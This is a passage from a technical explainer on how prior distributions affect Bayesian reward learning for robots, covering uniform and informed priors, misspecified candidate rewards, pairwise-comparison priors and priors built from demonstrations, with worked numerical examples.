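A vehicle that acts on the swapped ranking still drives to passengers and avoids everything else. The swap lowers its reward only when it has to hit something, because it then picks the parked car over the roadblock and loses 5 instead of 1. If this happens in one event out of 20 and the other 19 are passengers, the vehicle earns 109, compared with 113 under the true ranking. A vehicle that acts on the reversed ranking aims for parked cars and loses 100 if it hits 20 of them.

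Average tau does not show how much reward the vehicle loses from each ranking error. Correcting the swapped ranking to the true one raises tau by 2/3, but the vehicle earns only 4 more reward over 20 events. Moving from the reversed ranking to the swapped one raises tau by twice as much, and the vehicle earns 209 more.

The vehicle's behaviour also affects how quickly the system corrects each error. In the prior test, the vehicle's random plans gave people plenty of crashes to react to. Cui and colleagues expect learning to go differently when the vehicle acts on its current belief. If it acts on the swapped ranking and only one event in 20 is a crash, it needs about 780 events to reach 39 crashes, but a Robotaxi episode lasts only 200 steps. A vehicle that acts on the reversed ranking keeps hitting parked cars, and each collision shifts the log odds by 0.74 towards the true ranking. After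 six collisions, the reversed ranking is no longer more probable than the true one, although the vehicle may still drive into a roadblock before it settles on picking up passengers.

The reversed ranking therefore does more damage per event but is corrected quickly. The six parked cars lowered the vehicle's reward by 66, an average of 11 each, compared with picking up six passengers. The swapped ranking loses 4 per crash, or 156 over 39 crashes. In a task where the robot often has to choose between two bad outcomes, such as driving down a narrow street full of obstacles, the swapped ranking could easily lose more reward than the reversed one.

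*Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* measures a similar effect with Thompson sampling, a method that picks each option with a probability equal to the current estimate of its chance of being the best. Once one option is fairly likely to be the best, the method rarely tests the others. It needed over 60% more trials to reach 95% confidence than a version that regularly tests a rival option, and over 250% more to reach 99%. This may help explain why three of the live Robotaxi trials only narrowed the choice to the two rankings that put passengers first, although those two would be hard to separate even with more crashes.

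### The case for a uniform prior

Cui and colleagues recommend a uniform prior unless there is a justification for a biased one, because the results were sensitive to the prior. The rule for the number of events needed supports this advice. A uniform prior makes all rankings equally probable at the start, so the true ranking never needs extra events to overtake one that started out more probable. Under any other prior, at least one ranking starts out less probable than another, and that ranking might be the true one.

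A biased prior can still do better than a uniform one if the designer is right. In the noisy example, with only the true ranking and the swapped one considered, the true ranking leads after ten crashes in 74% of runs that start from even odds. Prior odds of 45 to 1 in its favour raise this to over 99%, and the same odds against it lower it to 4%. A designer who gives one of the two rankings odds of 45 to 1 would therefore have to pick the right one about 73% of the time to match the uniform prior. Odds of 45 to 1 imply being right about 98% of the time, so a designer who is right in 80% of cases should use odds of 4 to 1.

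The Robotaxi test shows what happens after a good or a bad guess about the ranking. It can't show how often designers guess right, because the researchers already knew the correct ranking when they chose which one to favour. Evidence from elsewhere can make a good guess more likely. For example, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) reports that an informed prior sped up reward learning, though early results were worse when the prior was wrong about which features needed correcting.

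Some later work on unintended feedback uses no explicit prior. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people make pizzas with a robot and inferred their preferences from their actions and button presses. The system searched for the preferences that made this feedback most likely, which is equivalent to a MAP estimate under a uniform prior.

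### Limits of the test

The test used one game with three types of object and six possible rankings. Cui, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in *Demonstration of the EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that their method as a whole has so far used only a single training task and similar test tasks. With more types of object, more pairs of rankings would differ only in the order of two similar events, so a prior would have more chances to favour a ranking that is slightly wrong.

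Pooling the faces probably made recovery look easier than it would be for one person, because a random draw mixes faces the network reads well with faces it reads badly. A robot at home may have only one person to watch, and if the network misreads that person's frowns, seeing more of them will not help. Shuffling the events also breaks up long stretches in which someone was bored or annoyed. The 100 repetitions all drew on the same pool, so they show how much the choice and order of events matter, but not how the results would vary with a different group of 17 people.

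The test also assumed that people react to an event in the same way throughout. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several earlier methods for inferring rewards make a similar assumption, treating a person's way of acting as fixed over time. For deliberate feedback, *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) provides direct evidence against the test's assumption. In that study, people online trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. In the last of three episodes, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route, and people rated each step from −50 to 50. The first step got an average of +9.8 from people whose dog had previously run through the forbidden squares, −18.3 from those whose dog had already been taking the roundabout route, and −10.8 from those whose dog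 had been taking the best route.

If facial reactions work the same way, someone who has just watched three parked cars get hit may look relieved when the vehicle only hits a roadblock. A network trained on reactions to a vehicle that never improves could then misread reactions to one that improves.

Faces may also become less expressive over time. In *REACT*, Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) recorded 72 people playing Space Invaders with a robot that sometimes crossed to their side of the screen to help. Players' faces moved less during these visits in the last two games than in the two before. But the visits also differed, because in the last two games the robot came only once, after clearing its own side. Another 40 people, photographed by a different robot, became slightly less expressive over 24 robot actions, but the correlation was weak.

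Even a gradual decline in the evidence from each crash could keep the feedback from overcoming a strong prior. In the example with the swapped ranking, suppose each crash shifts the log odds by 3% less than the one before, because the faces give the network less information. The shifts then add up to at most 3.34, however many crashes people watch, so the true ranking never makes up its initial deficit of 3.81.

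## Choosing the candidate rewards and a default prior

In the Robotaxi tests, the true ranking was always among the candidates, because the researchers had written the reward function. Most designers don't know the reward values in advance, so they have to decide which reward functions to treat as possible and how to divide the prior probability among them. Either decision can rule out a ranking, or make it very improbable, without the designer noticing.

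### Rankings, feature weights and state rewards

A list of possible rankings of the outcomes is the simplest set of candidates. A computer can update the probability of every ranking exactly, as in Robotaxi, and anyone can read the result. But the list grows quickly with the number of outcomes. Three outcomes have 6 rankings, five have 120 and ten have 3,628,800. A ranking also leaves out how much the rewards differ between outcomes, so the designer has to supply the reward values separately.

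Another option is to describe each outcome by a few features and give each feature a weight:

R(outcome) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

For the coffee robot, φ₁ might be the time a route takes and φ₂ the length of carpet it crosses. Two weights then determine the reward for every route, including routes in buildings the robot has never entered. But the reward can only be a weighted sum of the chosen features. If a person minds the robot crossing the carpet only when its wheels are wet, no pair of weights matches that preference.

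Ramachandran and Amir instead give every state its own reward. Their candidates can represent any pattern of rewards over the states, but exclude rewards for actions to avoid overfitting. The drawback is the number of unknowns. On an office floor divided into 400 squares, the robot has to infer 400 rewards, and a demonstration that crosses 30 squares provides little evidence about most of the others. The prior largely determines those rewards, and none of the 400 is useful on another floor.

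### When the true reward function is missing

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away because it is too close to their body. The robot's features include the distance to the table but not to the person. The push also happens to bring the arm nearer the table, so the robot wrongly learns to stay close to it.

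Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't prevent this mistake, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another. Suppose the coffee robot can take a short route over the carpet, a long route around it, or a route through the kitchen. The person always steers it through the kitchen to keep it away from a meeting room, but no candidate takes the meeting room into account. "Speed" assigns a reward of 1 to the short route, 0.2 to the kitchen route and 0 to the long route. "Carpet" assigns 1 to the long route and 0 to the others. With β fixed at 3, the person would choose the kitchen 8.0% of the time under "speed" and 4.5% under "carpet". After five demonstrations, a robot that started with even odds gives "speed" a probability of 94%, although "speed" explains the person's choices very badly.

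One remedy is to infer β along with the reward function, as Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) do in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* by keeping a joint belief over the feature weights and β. In the kitchen example, suppose β could be either 0 or 3, with equal prior probability. After the same five demonstrations, β = 0 has a probability of over 99.9%, and "speed" and "carpet" are back at 50% each. At β = 0 every candidate predicts random choices, so the odds between them stay at their prior values whatever the feedback.

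The researchers tried this on a robot arm carrying a cup, with three features: efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop. They started from a uniform prior and fixed the length of the weight vector at 1 so that values of β were comparable across candidates. A perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table gave a high probability to the correct weights and the highest value of β. A real person's noisier demonstration gave the same weights but a lower β. When the simulated demonstrator kept the cup away from a person's body, which was not among the features, the probability spread almost evenly over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

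A low β can serve as a warning. If the most probable β is below some threshold for every candidate reward, the robot can stop and ask what the person wants, or ignore the input and carry on.

Joint inference is too slow while someone is pushing the arm, so Bobu and colleagues had used a quicker estimate in the 2018 study:

β̂ = k / ( 2 ( |u|² − |u\*|² ) )

Here u is the person's push, k is the number of dimensions in which they can push, and u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Suppose k is 7 and the push has a squared size of 10. If a push of squared size 9 would have had the same effect on the known features, β̂ is 3.5, which suggests the person meant to change them. If a push of squared size 2 would have been enough, β̂ is only 0.44, and the person was probably correcting something else. The robot combines this estimate with a prior that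 gives each explanation a probability of one half, and changes its weights less when the person was probably correcting something else.

Twelve people corrected a robot arm in four tasks, using both this cautious method and one that learned fully from every push. When the correction concerned a missing feature, the cautious method produced behaviour significantly closer to what the person wanted (p = 0.001). When the robot's model already included the feature, the two methods did equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious method. However, the robot still didn't learn the missing feature, so its original mistake remained.

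Adding features makes it less likely that the true reward function is missing from the candidates, but it can make an omission harder to detect. As Bobu and colleagues point out, a large set of candidates usually contains one that explains any single correction fairly well, so the robot can mistake a missing feature for ordinary noise. The robot can detect the omission only after many varied corrections, when no candidate can explain all of them.

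### What a uniform prior is uniform over

A designer who wants to favour nothing will usually pick a uniform prior, but probability spread evenly over one quantity can be very uneven over another. Consider three trajectories described by two features, speed and quietness. Trajectory A is fast and noisy, with features (1, 0). Trajectory B is slow and quiet, with features (0, 1). Trajectory C is a compromise, with features (0.5, 0.5). Their rewards are:

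R(A) = w₁

R(B) = w₂

R(C) = 0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂

C's reward is the average of the other two, so C always comes in the middle. If w₁ is larger than w₂, the ranking is A, C, B, and if w₂ is larger, it is B, C, A. A uniform prior over the direction of the weights therefore gives each of these rankings a probability of 1/2 and the other four a probability of zero. The table also shows what happens if C improves slightly, to (0.6, 0.6).

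| Ranking, best first | Uniform over rankings | Uniform over directions, C at (0.5, 0.5) | Uniform over directions, C at (0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.437 |
| B, C, A | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.437 |
| C, A, B | 0.167 | 0 | 0.031 |
| C, B, A | 0.167 | 0 | 0.031 |
| A, B, C | 0.167 | 0 | 0.031 |
| B, A, C | 0.167 | 0 | 0.031 |

Many people like a compromise best. With C at (0.5, 0.5), the system cannot learn this preference from any amount of feedback, and it has to treat a person's repeated choice of C as noise. Changing the prior over the weights would not help, because no pair of weights puts C first. The designer would have to add a feature, such as the product of speed and quietness, which is 0.25 for C and zero for the other two.

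With C at (0.6, 0.6), the system can learn that C is best, but it initially assigns this a probability of only 6%, compared with 33% under a uniform prior over rankings. Neither figure is correct in itself. The 6% reflects real knowledge if the person's reward is in fact a weighted sum of the two features, but it is an unintended side effect if the designer chose a weighted sum only for convenience.

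With dozens of trajectories and features, such accidents are hard to see in advance. A simple check is to draw a few thousand reward functions from the prior, rank the outcomes under each, and count how often each outcome comes first. If an outcome never comes first in the sample, it would take strong feedback to make it rank first, and even that might not be enough.

A uniform prior over a finite list also depends on how the designer wrote the list. If the list contains three slightly different versions of "speed" and one of "carpet", the uniform prior gives "speed" a combined probability of 3/4. Likewise, a uniform prior over a grid of weights depends on how the points are spaced.

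### Uniform priors for comparisons

The same problem arises with a single pair of options. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the designer could spread the prior evenly over the probability that option A wins a comparison, or over the reward gap between A and B. Spreading it evenly over the gap is an extreme choice, even though it sounds just as neutral. If the gap can lie anywhere between −100 and 100, there is a 95% chance that one option's reward exceeds the other's by more than 5. With a gap that large, the person would choose the higher-reward option over 99% of the time, so this prior makes it almost certain that the person hardly ever makes a mistake.

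Whelan describes three priors for a pair of options that all have the same form, where θ is the probability that A wins:

P(θ) ∝ θᵃ⁻¹ (1 − θ)ᵃ⁻¹

The number a acts like a wins and a losses that the system has seen in advance. After the real comparisons, the posterior mean of θ is:

estimated win probability = (wins + a) / (comparisons + 2a)

| Prior | a | After 3 wins out of 3 | After 30 wins out of 30 |
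|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over win probability | 1 | 0.80 | 0.969 |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 0.875 | 0.984 |
| Haldane (uniform over the reward gap) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Three wins are weak evidence, so the prior strongly affects what the system infers from them. A win probability of 0.80 corresponds to a reward gap of 1.4, 0.875 to a gap of 1.9, and 1 to an infinite gap. The Haldane figure is a limit as a approaches zero, because the Haldane prior has no finite total probability and, after three straight wins, neither does its posterior. All three priors put A first, so the choice of prior matters more for the size of the gap than for the order of these two options. With several options, it can still affect which comes first if some have appeared in only a few comparisons.

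### Four requirements for a larger set of options

With more than two options, a default prior can have less obvious faults. Whelan sets four requirements for a prior over the strengths of sports teams, which carry over to the rewards of any set of options:

- Swapping two options should leave the prior unchanged.
- Swapping winning and losing should leave it unchanged, which means that reversing the sign of every reward makes no difference.
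- The total probability should be finite, so that it can be scaled to 1.
- Removing an option should give the same prior for the rest as if that option had never been on the list.

Five of the priors he examines fail one requirement each, and two pass all four.

| Prior | How it spreads the probability | Requirement it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane | Evenly over all reward gaps, without limit | Finite total |
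| Maximum entropy | As evenly as possible over the win probabilities | Removing an option |
| Jeffreys | By how much the comparisons would reveal about the rewards | Removing an option |
| Dirichlet | Over strengths that add up to 1 | Swapping winning and losing |
| Conjugate | As if every pair had already split some comparisons evenly | Removing an option |
| Independent Gaussian | As a separate bell curve for each option's reward | None |
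| Generalised logistic (Type III) | As if each option had split some comparisons with one imaginary opponent | None |

The removal requirement matters because designers often list outcomes that never appear in the feedback. Suppose a person is about to compare A and B twice. Under the Jeffreys prior for two options, the probability that the same option wins both times is 0.75. Adding a third option that nobody will compare with anything raises this probability to 0.784. The conjugate prior has a similar fault, because each new option adds imaginary comparisons with A and with B, which link A and B indirectly. The generalised logistic prior avoids this because all its imaginary comparisons are between an option and the same imaginary opponent, whose strength is fixed.

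The Dirichlet prior treats good and bad outliers differently. With three options and all its parameters set to 1, one option is about three times as likely to be 3 units worse than two equal others as it is to be 3 units better. This asymmetry is arbitrary for sports teams. It might be reasonable for a household robot, since a few outcomes, such as scalding someone, are far worse than the best outcomes are good. But the designer should choose it deliberately.

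Whelan wanted ratings based only on results, so using prior knowledge to distinguish between teams would have been unfair. Fairness doesn't require the designer of a coffee robot to treat a spill like any other outcome. The requirement about swapping options therefore suits a default prior, but someone with good evidence that one outcome is worse than another has reason to break it. The requirements about the finite total and removing an option still apply.

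### The shape of the prior over state rewards

When every state has its own reward, feedback often shows only the sum of several states' rewards. Suppose the coffee robot has learned that the rewards of three squares in a stretch of corridor add up to 3. Each square could be worth 1, or nearly all of the reward could come from one square, such as the one next to someone's desk. The shape of the prior determines which explanation is more probable.

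Ramachandran and Amir describe four shapes. In each case, the reward r of one state is independent of the rewards of the others:

- Uniform: P(r) is constant between −Rmax and Rmax.
- Gaussian: P(r) ∝ exp(−r² / 2σ²)
- Laplace: P(r) ∝ exp(−|r| / 2σ)
- Beta: P(r) ∝ 1 / √( (r/Rmax) (1 − r/Rmax) )

"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" recommends a uniform prior when the designer knows nothing about the rewards, and a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states have rewards close to zero. It recommends a beta prior for planning problems, where most states have low rewards and a few goal states have high rewards. The table compares evenly split rewards of (1, 1, 1) with concentrated rewards of (2.9, 0.05, 0.05), using σ = 1 for the Gaussian prior and Rmax = 3 for the uniform and beta priors.

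| Prior | Reward structure it suits | Prior odds between the two splits |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Any, within the bounds | Even |
| Gaussian | Many small rewards | 15 to 1 for the even split |
| Laplace | Mostly near zero, with occasional large rewards | Even |
| Beta | Rewards near the top or bottom of the range | 36 to 1 for the concentrated split |

The Gaussian prior penalises the square of each reward, so it penalises one large reward much more than several small ones with the same total absolute size. The Laplace prior penalises the absolute size itself, so it treats both cases equally. Its penalty also stays equally steep down to zero, so a MAP estimate under a Laplace prior tends to set unneeded rewards to exactly zero, while a Gaussian prior usually leaves them small but not zero.

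The beta formula doesn't quite match its description. It is symmetrical, so on average half of the states have rewards in the upper half of the range, whereas a planning problem has only a few goals. Unequal parameters such as 0.1 and 0.9, which give an average reward of one tenth of the range, fit such a problem much better. The formula also covers only rewards between 0 and Rmax, so the designer has to shift the scale to allow penalties.

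A prior with the wrong shape can still work when there is enough evidence. In Ramachandran and Amir's main experiments, the true rewards came from a Gaussian distribution while the system used a uniform prior, and its estimates were closer to the truth than those of an earlier non-Bayesian method. The experiments didn't include a Gaussian prior, so they don't show how much the mismatch reduced accuracy.

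*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) uses a Dirichlet prior on the rewards themselves, which makes them non-negative and fixes their sum at 1. This separates the reward function from the rationality parameter β, because the system can no longer double all the rewards and halve β. But the system can then raise the reward of one state only by lowering the rewards of others.

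### Linking the rewards of similar states

Similar states often have similar rewards, which independent priors don't capture. Ramachandran and Amir tested a prior that links these rewards, using simulated adventure games in which a player explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. A state records the player's position and facts such as whether they have a key and whether a door is locked. Neighbouring states in these games often have similar rewards because, for example, it hardly matters whether the door is locked once the player has the treasure.

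The researchers borrowed their prior from the Ising model, which physicists use to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet line up:

P(R) = (1/Z) exp( −J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s) )

The first sum covers all pairs of neighbouring states, and the second covers all states. J sets how strongly neighbours influence each other, H shifts all the rewards up or down, and Z makes the total probability 1. In games with 10 to 1,000 states, the Ising prior gave rewards significantly closer to the true ones than a uniform or Gaussian prior did. This is good evidence for the prior's structure, because only the prior differed between the methods compared. But the researchers chose games in which they expected neighbouring states to have similar rewards, so the result is weak evidence about problems without that pattern.

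Anyone who copies the formula should check the sign of J, because the printed version favours agreement between neighbours only when J is negative. A positive J lowers the probability when two neighbours both have a reward of 1, since their product is 1, and raises it when one has 1 and the other −1. Physicists usually write the model with the opposite sign, so a designer who assumes the usual convention would get a prior that favours disagreement.

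The link between neighbouring states helps when feedback is scarce. Suppose each state's reward is either 1 or −1, the states form a line, J is −0.5 and H is 0. If the feedback shows that the first state has reward 1, the second state also has reward 1 with probability 0.73, and the third with probability 0.61. Under an independent prior with even odds, both probabilities would stay at 0.50 until the person gave feedback about those states.

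If rewards can take any value, the Ising prior favours large rewards as well as similar ones, because the product of two neighbouring rewards is larger when both are 1 than when both are 0.1. Without a limit on the size of the rewards, the total probability would be infinite.

A Gaussian process also links similar states, but without this problem. It is a prior over functions in which the values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. In Levine, Koltun and Popović, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, the covariance between the rewards of two states depends on how far apart their features x and x′ are:

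k(x, x′) = v exp( −½ Σ λᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² )

Here v sets the typical size of the rewards, and λᵢ sets how much feature i matters. With one feature and λ = 1, states one unit apart have a correlation of 0.61, and states three units apart have almost none. If λᵢ is zero, feature i has no effect on the reward. The method learns these values from the demonstrations, so it can drop irrelevant features. A further prior over the values keeps them from collapsing to zero, which would make different states' rewards identical.

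One test of the method used a simulated highway where the driver should go fast but slow down near police cars. A weighted sum of speed and distance from the police cannot represent this, because it would give the same bonus for speed everywhere. The Gaussian process learned from human demonstrations to penalise speeding near the police, while two earlier methods did not. In a grid world where only two colours of object mattered, adding irrelevant colours affected the Gaussian process less than it affected the earlier methods. These comparisons are between whole methods, so the prior may not explain all of the difference.

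Researchers still use this kind of prior for comparisons. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives an example in which a robot infers a hidden curve of preferences over a single number between 1 and 9. The robot starts from a Gaussian process and receives 8 comparisons, then 30. After 30, its average estimate produces the same preferences as the true curve, although the two curves are not identical. The simulated person makes no mistakes, so all curves that rank the options in the same order fit the comparisons equally well, and the sizes of the gaps in value between options come from the prior. If the person made mistakes more often when two options were close in value, the pattern of mistakes would give some evidence about the gaps.

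The width of the prior can also affect safety. Benavoli and colleagues show that a robot will defer to a person who makes mistakes only if it represents its uncertainty about what that person wants. A prior that is too narrow would make the robot overconfident and less likely to defer. Their analysis assumes that the robot has the correct prior settings and noise level, which a real robot usually would not have.

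A Gaussian process prior also needs a sensible mean, because the estimated reward returns to that mean far from any feedback. Designers often set it to zero. If the robot has learned mostly penalties, unfamiliar places with an estimated reward of zero will look better than familiar ones. A designer who wants a cautious robot can set the mean lower.

### A prior on how well the person acts

All the priors so far describe what the person wants. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf argue that it is more natural to start from how well the person acts. They find the Boltzmann form hard to justify and instead put a prior on how much reward the person loses compared with acting optimally.

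The method first infers which policies, or ways of acting, could have produced the demonstrations. For each policy and each candidate reward function, it calculates the policy's loss, which is the largest shortfall from optimal behaviour at any starting state. For each possible limit ε on the loss, it divides the probability among the candidates under which the policy's loss is below ε, and then averages over ε according to the prior.

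Suppose the person steers the coffee robot straight over the carpet, and there are three candidate rewards. This route is optimal under "speed", loses 1 under "mild dislike of carpet", and loses 3 under "strong dislike of carpet". Let the prior on ε fall off as exp(−ε), so small losses are more probable than large ones, and suppose the method divides the probability equally among the candidates it keeps.

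| Limit on the loss | Prior probability | Share for "speed" | Share for "mild dislike" | Share for "strong dislike" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.318 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0 |
| Above 3 | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Total | 1 | 0.808 | 0.176 | 0.017 |

A designer may find it easier to judge that a person rarely wastes more than a minute than to pick a value of β. But a candidate that gives every outcome the same reward makes all behaviour optimal, so its loss is always zero and the method always keeps it. Under the Boltzmann model, that candidate predicts random choices and loses probability whenever the person acts consistently. With the loss-based method, the designer has to remove such candidates or give them very little prior probability. Losses also depend on the scale of the rewards, so the candidates need a common scale.

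A companion paper, *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011), keeps the Boltzmann form but puts a prior on β as well as on the rewards. In 100 random environments of each of two types, its method lost less reward than Ramachandran and Amir's. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis believe the older method did worse because of its restrictive prior, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. The new method had an advantage because the true rewards came from the same family of distributions as its prior, and Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also report that the older method's results depended heavily on its starting point.

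### What speaks for each default

For a short list of rankings, a uniform prior is the easiest to defend because it gives no wrong ranking a higher initial probability than the true one, and readers can check it easily. For feature weights, a uniform prior over directions treats all features alike if their scales are comparable. If one feature is in seconds and another in metres, the choice of units affects how much probability the prior gives each reward function, so the designer should rescale the features first.

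For comparisons between many options, the independent Gaussian prior has the most advantages. The designer can add or remove options without changing the prior on the others, and only has to choose the standard deviation σ. With σ = 1, about 95% of pairs have a win probability between 6% and 94%. With σ = 5, the person would choose the same option more than 99% of the time in slightly more than half of all pairs, which is too extreme for most kinds of feedback. The generalised logistic prior has the same advantages, and the designer can apply it by adding imaginary comparisons to the data. Standard Bradley-Terry software will then produce the MAP estimate.

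For state rewards, a Laplace prior is a reasonable start when only a few states matter, and a skewed beta prior suits tasks with a few clear goals. If similar states probably have similar rewards, linking those rewards in the prior can help more than changing the shape of each state's prior, especially when the person has demonstrated only a small part of the task. A Gaussian process links rewards more flexibly than an Ising prior, but the designer has to choose features that capture which states are alike. A prior on the person's losses makes sense when the designer knows more about how bad typical mistakes are than about the rewards.

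## Building a prior from earlier evidence

Default priors contain no information about the particular person a system will learn from, but earlier evidence is often available. The person may have demonstrated the task, other people may have done something similar, or a language model may be able to predict from a description which features matter. A designer can use any of these to build an informed prior, which may justify departing from the uniform prior that Cui and colleagues recommend. The main objection is that mistakes in the source carry over into the prior. If the source overlaps with the later feedback, the system may also count the same evidence twice.

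### Demonstrations first, comparisons afterwards

A demonstration carries information about many features at once, but people often perform badly when they have to steer a robot arm from a keyboard. Comparing two options is easier to get right, but each comparison gives at most one bit of information. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) uses demonstrations to find roughly the right region of reward functions, then uses comparisons to search within it.

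Their candidates are vectors of feature weights, w, with a length of at most 1, and the system starts from a uniform prior over them. If Φ(ξ) is the total of each feature along a trajectory ξ, the belief after the demonstrations is:

P(w | demonstrations) ∝ exp( β Σ w · Φ(ξᵢ) )

This posterior becomes the prior for the comparisons. The system chooses each pair of trajectories so that either answer would rule out as much of the remaining probability as possible, and then updates on the person's choice.

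The formula omits the other trajectories the person could have taken, which also affect a demonstration's probability in the Boltzmann model. If every available trajectory has a height of 0.5, a demonstration gives no evidence about whether the person cares about height, but with β = 1 the formula still makes a weight of +1 on height 2.7 times as probable as a weight of −1. Subtracting each feature's average over the available trajectories fixes this case.

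The researchers tested the method on three simulated tasks. For each, they gave the system one demonstration and 10 comparisons, then counted how many comparisons it needed to reach the same accuracy without the demonstration.

| Task | Comparisons after one demonstration | Comparisons without a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

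One demonstration therefore saved between 10 and 25 comparisons. More demonstrations didn't always help. On the reaching task, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, although still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to low-quality demonstrations, which concentrated the prior further from the true reward.

Extra demonstrations cancel out errors only if the errors differ. Suppose awkward controls bias every demonstration in the same direction, and each one shifts the log odds by 0.5 towards a wrong set of weights, while each comparison shifts them back by 0.4. After one demonstration, it takes two comparisons to make the true weights more probable again, and after three demonstrations it takes four.

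In a study with a physical robot arm, 15 people trained one robot with five demonstrations and another with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged that the second robot did the task better, and preferred its training method (p = 0.02 for both). Several robots trained only on demonstrations had put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle. When the obstacle was closer to them than in training, they didn't reach for the goal.

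This is fairly good evidence that comparisons can correct a prior built from poor demonstrations. It doesn't show how many comparisons a real person's demonstration saves, because nobody in the study trained a robot with comparisons alone, and the demonstrations in the simulations came from a planner trying to maximise the true reward.

### Keeping only what the demonstrations taught well

Someone concentrating on keeping a cup level during a demonstration may not notice how close the robot arm comes to their body. The demonstrations will still produce a weight for that distance, and the estimate may be wrong even when its uncertainty is low. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu correct the belief inferred from demonstrations before using it as a prior.

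Their method sorts the features into three groups. A language model picks out the features that are irrelevant to the task. For the rest, the method uses statistical patterns in the demonstrations to separate those the person taught well from those they neglected. It then fits a Gaussian distribution, with mean μ and covariance Σ, to the belief from the demonstrations, and edits it group by group:

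P(w) ∝ exp( −½ (w − m)ᵀ Λ (w − m) )

Here m is the new mean, and Λ is the precision matrix, the inverse of a covariance matrix. A higher precision means a tighter prior.

| Group of features | Mean m | Precision Λ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught well | μ for these features | Inverse of Σ for these features | Keeps what the demonstrations taught |
| Neglected | 0 | 0 | Flat, so comparisons decide |
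| Irrelevant | 0 | λ for each feature, on the diagonal | Holds the weight near zero |

All entries of Λ that link different groups are zero. The flat part still has a finite total probability, because the weight vector can't be longer than 1.

To set λ, the researchers ask GPT-5.2 ten times whether a feature is relevant. If most of the answers are "irrelevant", λ is the fraction of "irrelevant" answers times the median precision of the well-taught features. The size of the majority makes little difference, since six "irrelevant" answers give a standard deviation only 29% larger than ten do. But with five, the feature counts as relevant and the prior doesn't pull the feature's weight towards zero.

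Suppose a robot carries coffee past a laptop, a person and an apple. The table gives invented weights on the distance from each, with standard deviations.

| Distance from | True weight | After the demonstrations | Group | Informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.6 | 0.6 ± 0.2 | Taught well | 0.6 ± 0.2 |
| Person | 0.4 | −0.3 ± 0.2 | Neglected | Flat |
| Apple | 0 | 0.2 ± 0.2 | Irrelevant (8 votes of 10) | 0 ± 0.22 |

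The demonstrations favour a weight of −0.3 on the distance from the person over the true 0.4 by about 460 to 1. A robot that used this belief as its prior would use its first comparisons to correct this error. The informed prior makes the two weights equally likely. The robot also chooses better questions, because it looks for pairs of trajectories that would reduce its uncertainty, most of which is now about the weight on distance from the person.

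The researchers compared this prior with the standard method, which uses the uncorrected belief from the demonstrations. They simulated 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, and measured the true reward of the trajectories each robot ranked highest. The informed prior did better by 13.0% after 5 comparisons and by 11.3% after 10. The largest gain was 30.8%, after 4 comparisons in one combination. A prior that corrected only the irrelevant features beat the standard method by less, so much of the gain came from discarding what the demonstrations implied about neglected features.

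In a study with 12 people, the informed prior also led to significantly higher reward after 10 comparisons (p < 0.001). Telling people which feature to concentrate on helped about as much as the prior, and the two together helped most. However, the researchers gave the robot the true grouping of the features, simulated the demonstrations, and told participants what to aim for. The study therefore shows how well the prior works with real answers when the diagnosis is correct, but not how often the diagnosis would be correct with real demonstrations.

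In the simulations, the method had to identify which features the demonstrations had neglected, and it sometimes made mistakes. In one scene it marked the arm's height above the table as neglected, although the demonstrations had taught that feature well. This reset the mean and precision to zero, so the robot did worse than one given the true grouping until comparisons replaced the lost information.

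The opposite mistake, marking a neglected feature as well-taught, leaves the misleading weight in place, as the standard method does. If the language model wrongly labels a feature irrelevant, the damage depends on λ. In the example, if eight of the ten votes had been for labelling the distance from the person irrelevant, the prior would favour a weight of zero over the true 0.4 by only 5 to 1, which a few clear comparisons could overcome.

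### Learning a prior from other people and tasks

Other people's preferences can also help, if the system allows for differences between people. In their work on multiple tasks, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use a hierarchical prior, in which each task or person has its own reward function drawn from a shared distribution. The system learns this distribution along with the individual reward functions.

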